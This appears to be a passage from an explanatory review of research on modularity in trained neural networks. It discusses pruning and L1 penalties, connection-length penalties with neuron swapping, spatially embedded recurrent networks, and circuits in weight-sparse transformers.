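With only 3,000 random images, networks trained without dropout memorised every label. They were then more modular than their shuffled copies, by a slightly larger margin than networks trained on real digits. Learning therefore adds modularity beyond what sparsity explains, even when the task has no natural parts, as with random labels. So a network being more modular than its shuffled copies does not necessarily mean that it has divided its task into subproblems.

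Filan and colleagues also changed the task while keeping the architecture and the amount of pruning the same. They squeezed two pictures side by side into one image. In one version, both pictures belonged to the same class, and the network had to name it. In the other, the classes were chosen independently, and the network had to give the last digit of the sum of their class numbers. The second version is the more natural one to divide between two groups of neurons, each reading one picture. This table shows how far the networks' n-cut was below that of their copies:

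| Pictures | Task | Not pruned | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Same class | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Digits | Sum of classes | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Clothing | Same class | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Clothing | Sum of classes | 0.37 | 0.41 |

The sum task gave the larger difference in all four comparisons, and pruning increased the difference on every task. Both results resemble what Espinosa-Soto found in gene networks, where sparsity amplified the effect of selection for two patterns. But the evidence for amplification is mixed, because pruning increased the difference more on the sum task with digits and more on the same-class task with clothing. In absolute terms, the pruned clothing networks were more modular on the same-class task than on the sum task. The n-cut also doesn't measure whether any of the groups separate the left picture from the right.

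### Equally sparse networks with very different modularity

Density does not determine modularity. The last two rows of the first table show that networks with equally many connections can have very different modularity scores, even on the same task and with almost the same accuracy.

Adding an L1 penalty before pruning to the same density made the networks less modular than pruning alone did, possibly because the penalty leaves some neurons with no connections. Filan and colleagues left such neurons out of the calculation, so the remaining connections would be concentrated on fewer neurons. Those neurons would then have a higher average degree, which lowers modularity in random graphs.

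The shuffled copies of these L1 networks had an extremely low n-cut, probably more because of the shuffling than because of the networks themselves. If the penalty leaves a few strong connections among many weak ones, the strong ones must share neurons to carry a signal from the inputs to the outputs. Shuffling can place them anywhere, and strong connections that share no neurons act like the separate pairs in a very sparse random graph, which have an almost perfect n-cut. Copies that preserved the total weight at each neuron would be a fairer comparison.

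The same penalty had a different effect on another task. Filan and colleagues trained networks to calculate 512 polynomials of two numbers, all built from the same eight terms, such as x² and xy. With an L1 penalty and pruning, the n-cut was 6.67, compared with 8.47 for the copies and 8.01 for pruned networks without the penalty. The penalised networks made larger errors, so they may have learned a simpler version of the task. Still, one evidently can't predict an L1 penalty's effect on modularity from density alone.

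The last row concerns the search claim. Before training, Filan and colleagues randomly assigned each hidden neuron to one of ten groups, then strengthened the connections within groups and weakened those between them. After ordinary training and pruning, the networks were still highly modular, with a rough Q of 0.44. Their accuracy was 98.3%, compared with 98.4% for networks with an ordinary start.

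Highly modular solutions therefore exist at this density and work just as well, but gradient descent doesn't find them from an ordinary start. On the retina task, by contrast, reducing connections was enough to lead populations to highly modular networks. This may be because the retina networks were tiny and lost nearly every connection they didn't need, while the pruned networks still had tens of thousands. The groups in the modular start were also random, so there is no reason to expect them to match parts of the task.

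The extra modularity does not appear in every network either. Pruned small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across a whole image, were no more modular than their copies. Six large image-recognition networks, which Filan and colleagues had not pruned, were each more modular than at least 99 of their 100 copies, though sometimes by very little. The result also depends on the number of groups. When Filan and colleagues divided 40 pruned networks into two groups instead of 12, none was more modular than all its copies.

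### Short connections and few connections

On the retina task, a cost on the number of connections produced most of the effect of a cost on their length. For trained networks, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, compared a length penalty with plain L1. They gave every neuron a position, with each layer arranged along a line, and minimised

error + λ × Σ d|w|

where d is the length of the connection. It equals a constant plus A times the distance between the two neurons along the line. If A is zero, every connection has the same length and the penalty becomes an ordinary L1 penalty.

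Gradient descent often got stuck with long connections because it could not move the neurons. Liu and colleagues therefore let the program swap two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, whenever this reduced the total wiring cost. A swap doesn't change what the network computes.

They compared the methods on a task with four inputs, in which the network had to output x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. With L1 alone, the network became fairly sparse, but they did not consider it modular. Adding either the length penalty or swapping made it easier to interpret. With both, it had two clear parallel modules and a lower error than with L1 alone.

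Liu and colleagues judged modularity by looking at diagrams of the networks, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that locality matters more than sparsity. Swapping neurons' positions can make a diagram look much more modular without changing Q, since every connection still joins the same two neurons. A network trained with plain L1 might contain modules that are hard to see in a diagram because their neurons are scattered along the layer. Calculating Q for each network would settle this.

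The comparison also didn't hold density fixed. When Liu and colleagues removed the weakest parameters, networks trained with the length penalty had a better trade-off between size and error than those trained with L1 alone. If penalizing length leads to sparser working networks, sparsity could explain some of the apparent effect of locality.

In another experiment, one output depended only on x₂ and x₄, and the other only on x₁ and x₃. The network split into two unconnected modules, each with the correct inputs. The program could also swap the inputs, so their original order did not dictate the result. But connections between the two modules would not have been useful, so an L1 penalty alone might have removed them all.

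Modules in these networks do not always handle different parts of the task. Liu and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, and it developed three parallel modules. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. They interpret this as something like majority voting, in which all three modules contribute to the same answer.

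Recurrent networks, in which signals can circulate, have also become modular when training penalised connection length. Béna and Goodman note, however, that work on such spatial penalties has needed an additional penalty or optimisation technique, such as swapping, to get this result. That addition makes it harder to attribute the modularity to either sparsity or locality.

Sheeran and Ham (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, found that spatially embedded recurrent networks developed a more specific, orderly pattern of modular wiring than baseline networks. This pattern could be related to the constraints on distance and communication during training. Entropy measures how orderly the weights are, so this result does not establish that locality raises Q at equal density.

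The task also influences the wiring of such networks. In *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, recurrent networks had the spatial layout of a brain. Their wiring first came to reflect that layout, then reflected it less as the networks learned their task. A preference for short connections can therefore conflict with the connections a task requires, and the final wiring is a compromise between the two.

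### Small circuits in language models

Much of the current interest in sparse training comes from people who want to understand how language models work. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trained transformers in which most weights were zero. For each of several simple tasks, it then looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the model that could do the task with the rest disabled. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text about equally well. Disabling only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the models did rely on them.

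*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in these models have an understandable role, far more than in dense models.

Neither result measures modularity. The first is about the size of circuits, and the second is about the roles of individual weights. A model could have a small circuit for every task even if those circuits all shared many nodes, and damage to one circuit would then affect many tasks.

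Smaller circuits would overlap less by chance, even if training did nothing to separate them. If two tasks each used a random 16% of a model's connections, each circuit would share about 16% of its connections with the other. If the circuits were 16 times smaller and the model stayed the same size, each would share about 1%. To test whether sparse training separates functions, one would have to compare the overlap between circuits for different tasks with the overlap expected by chance for circuits of the same size.
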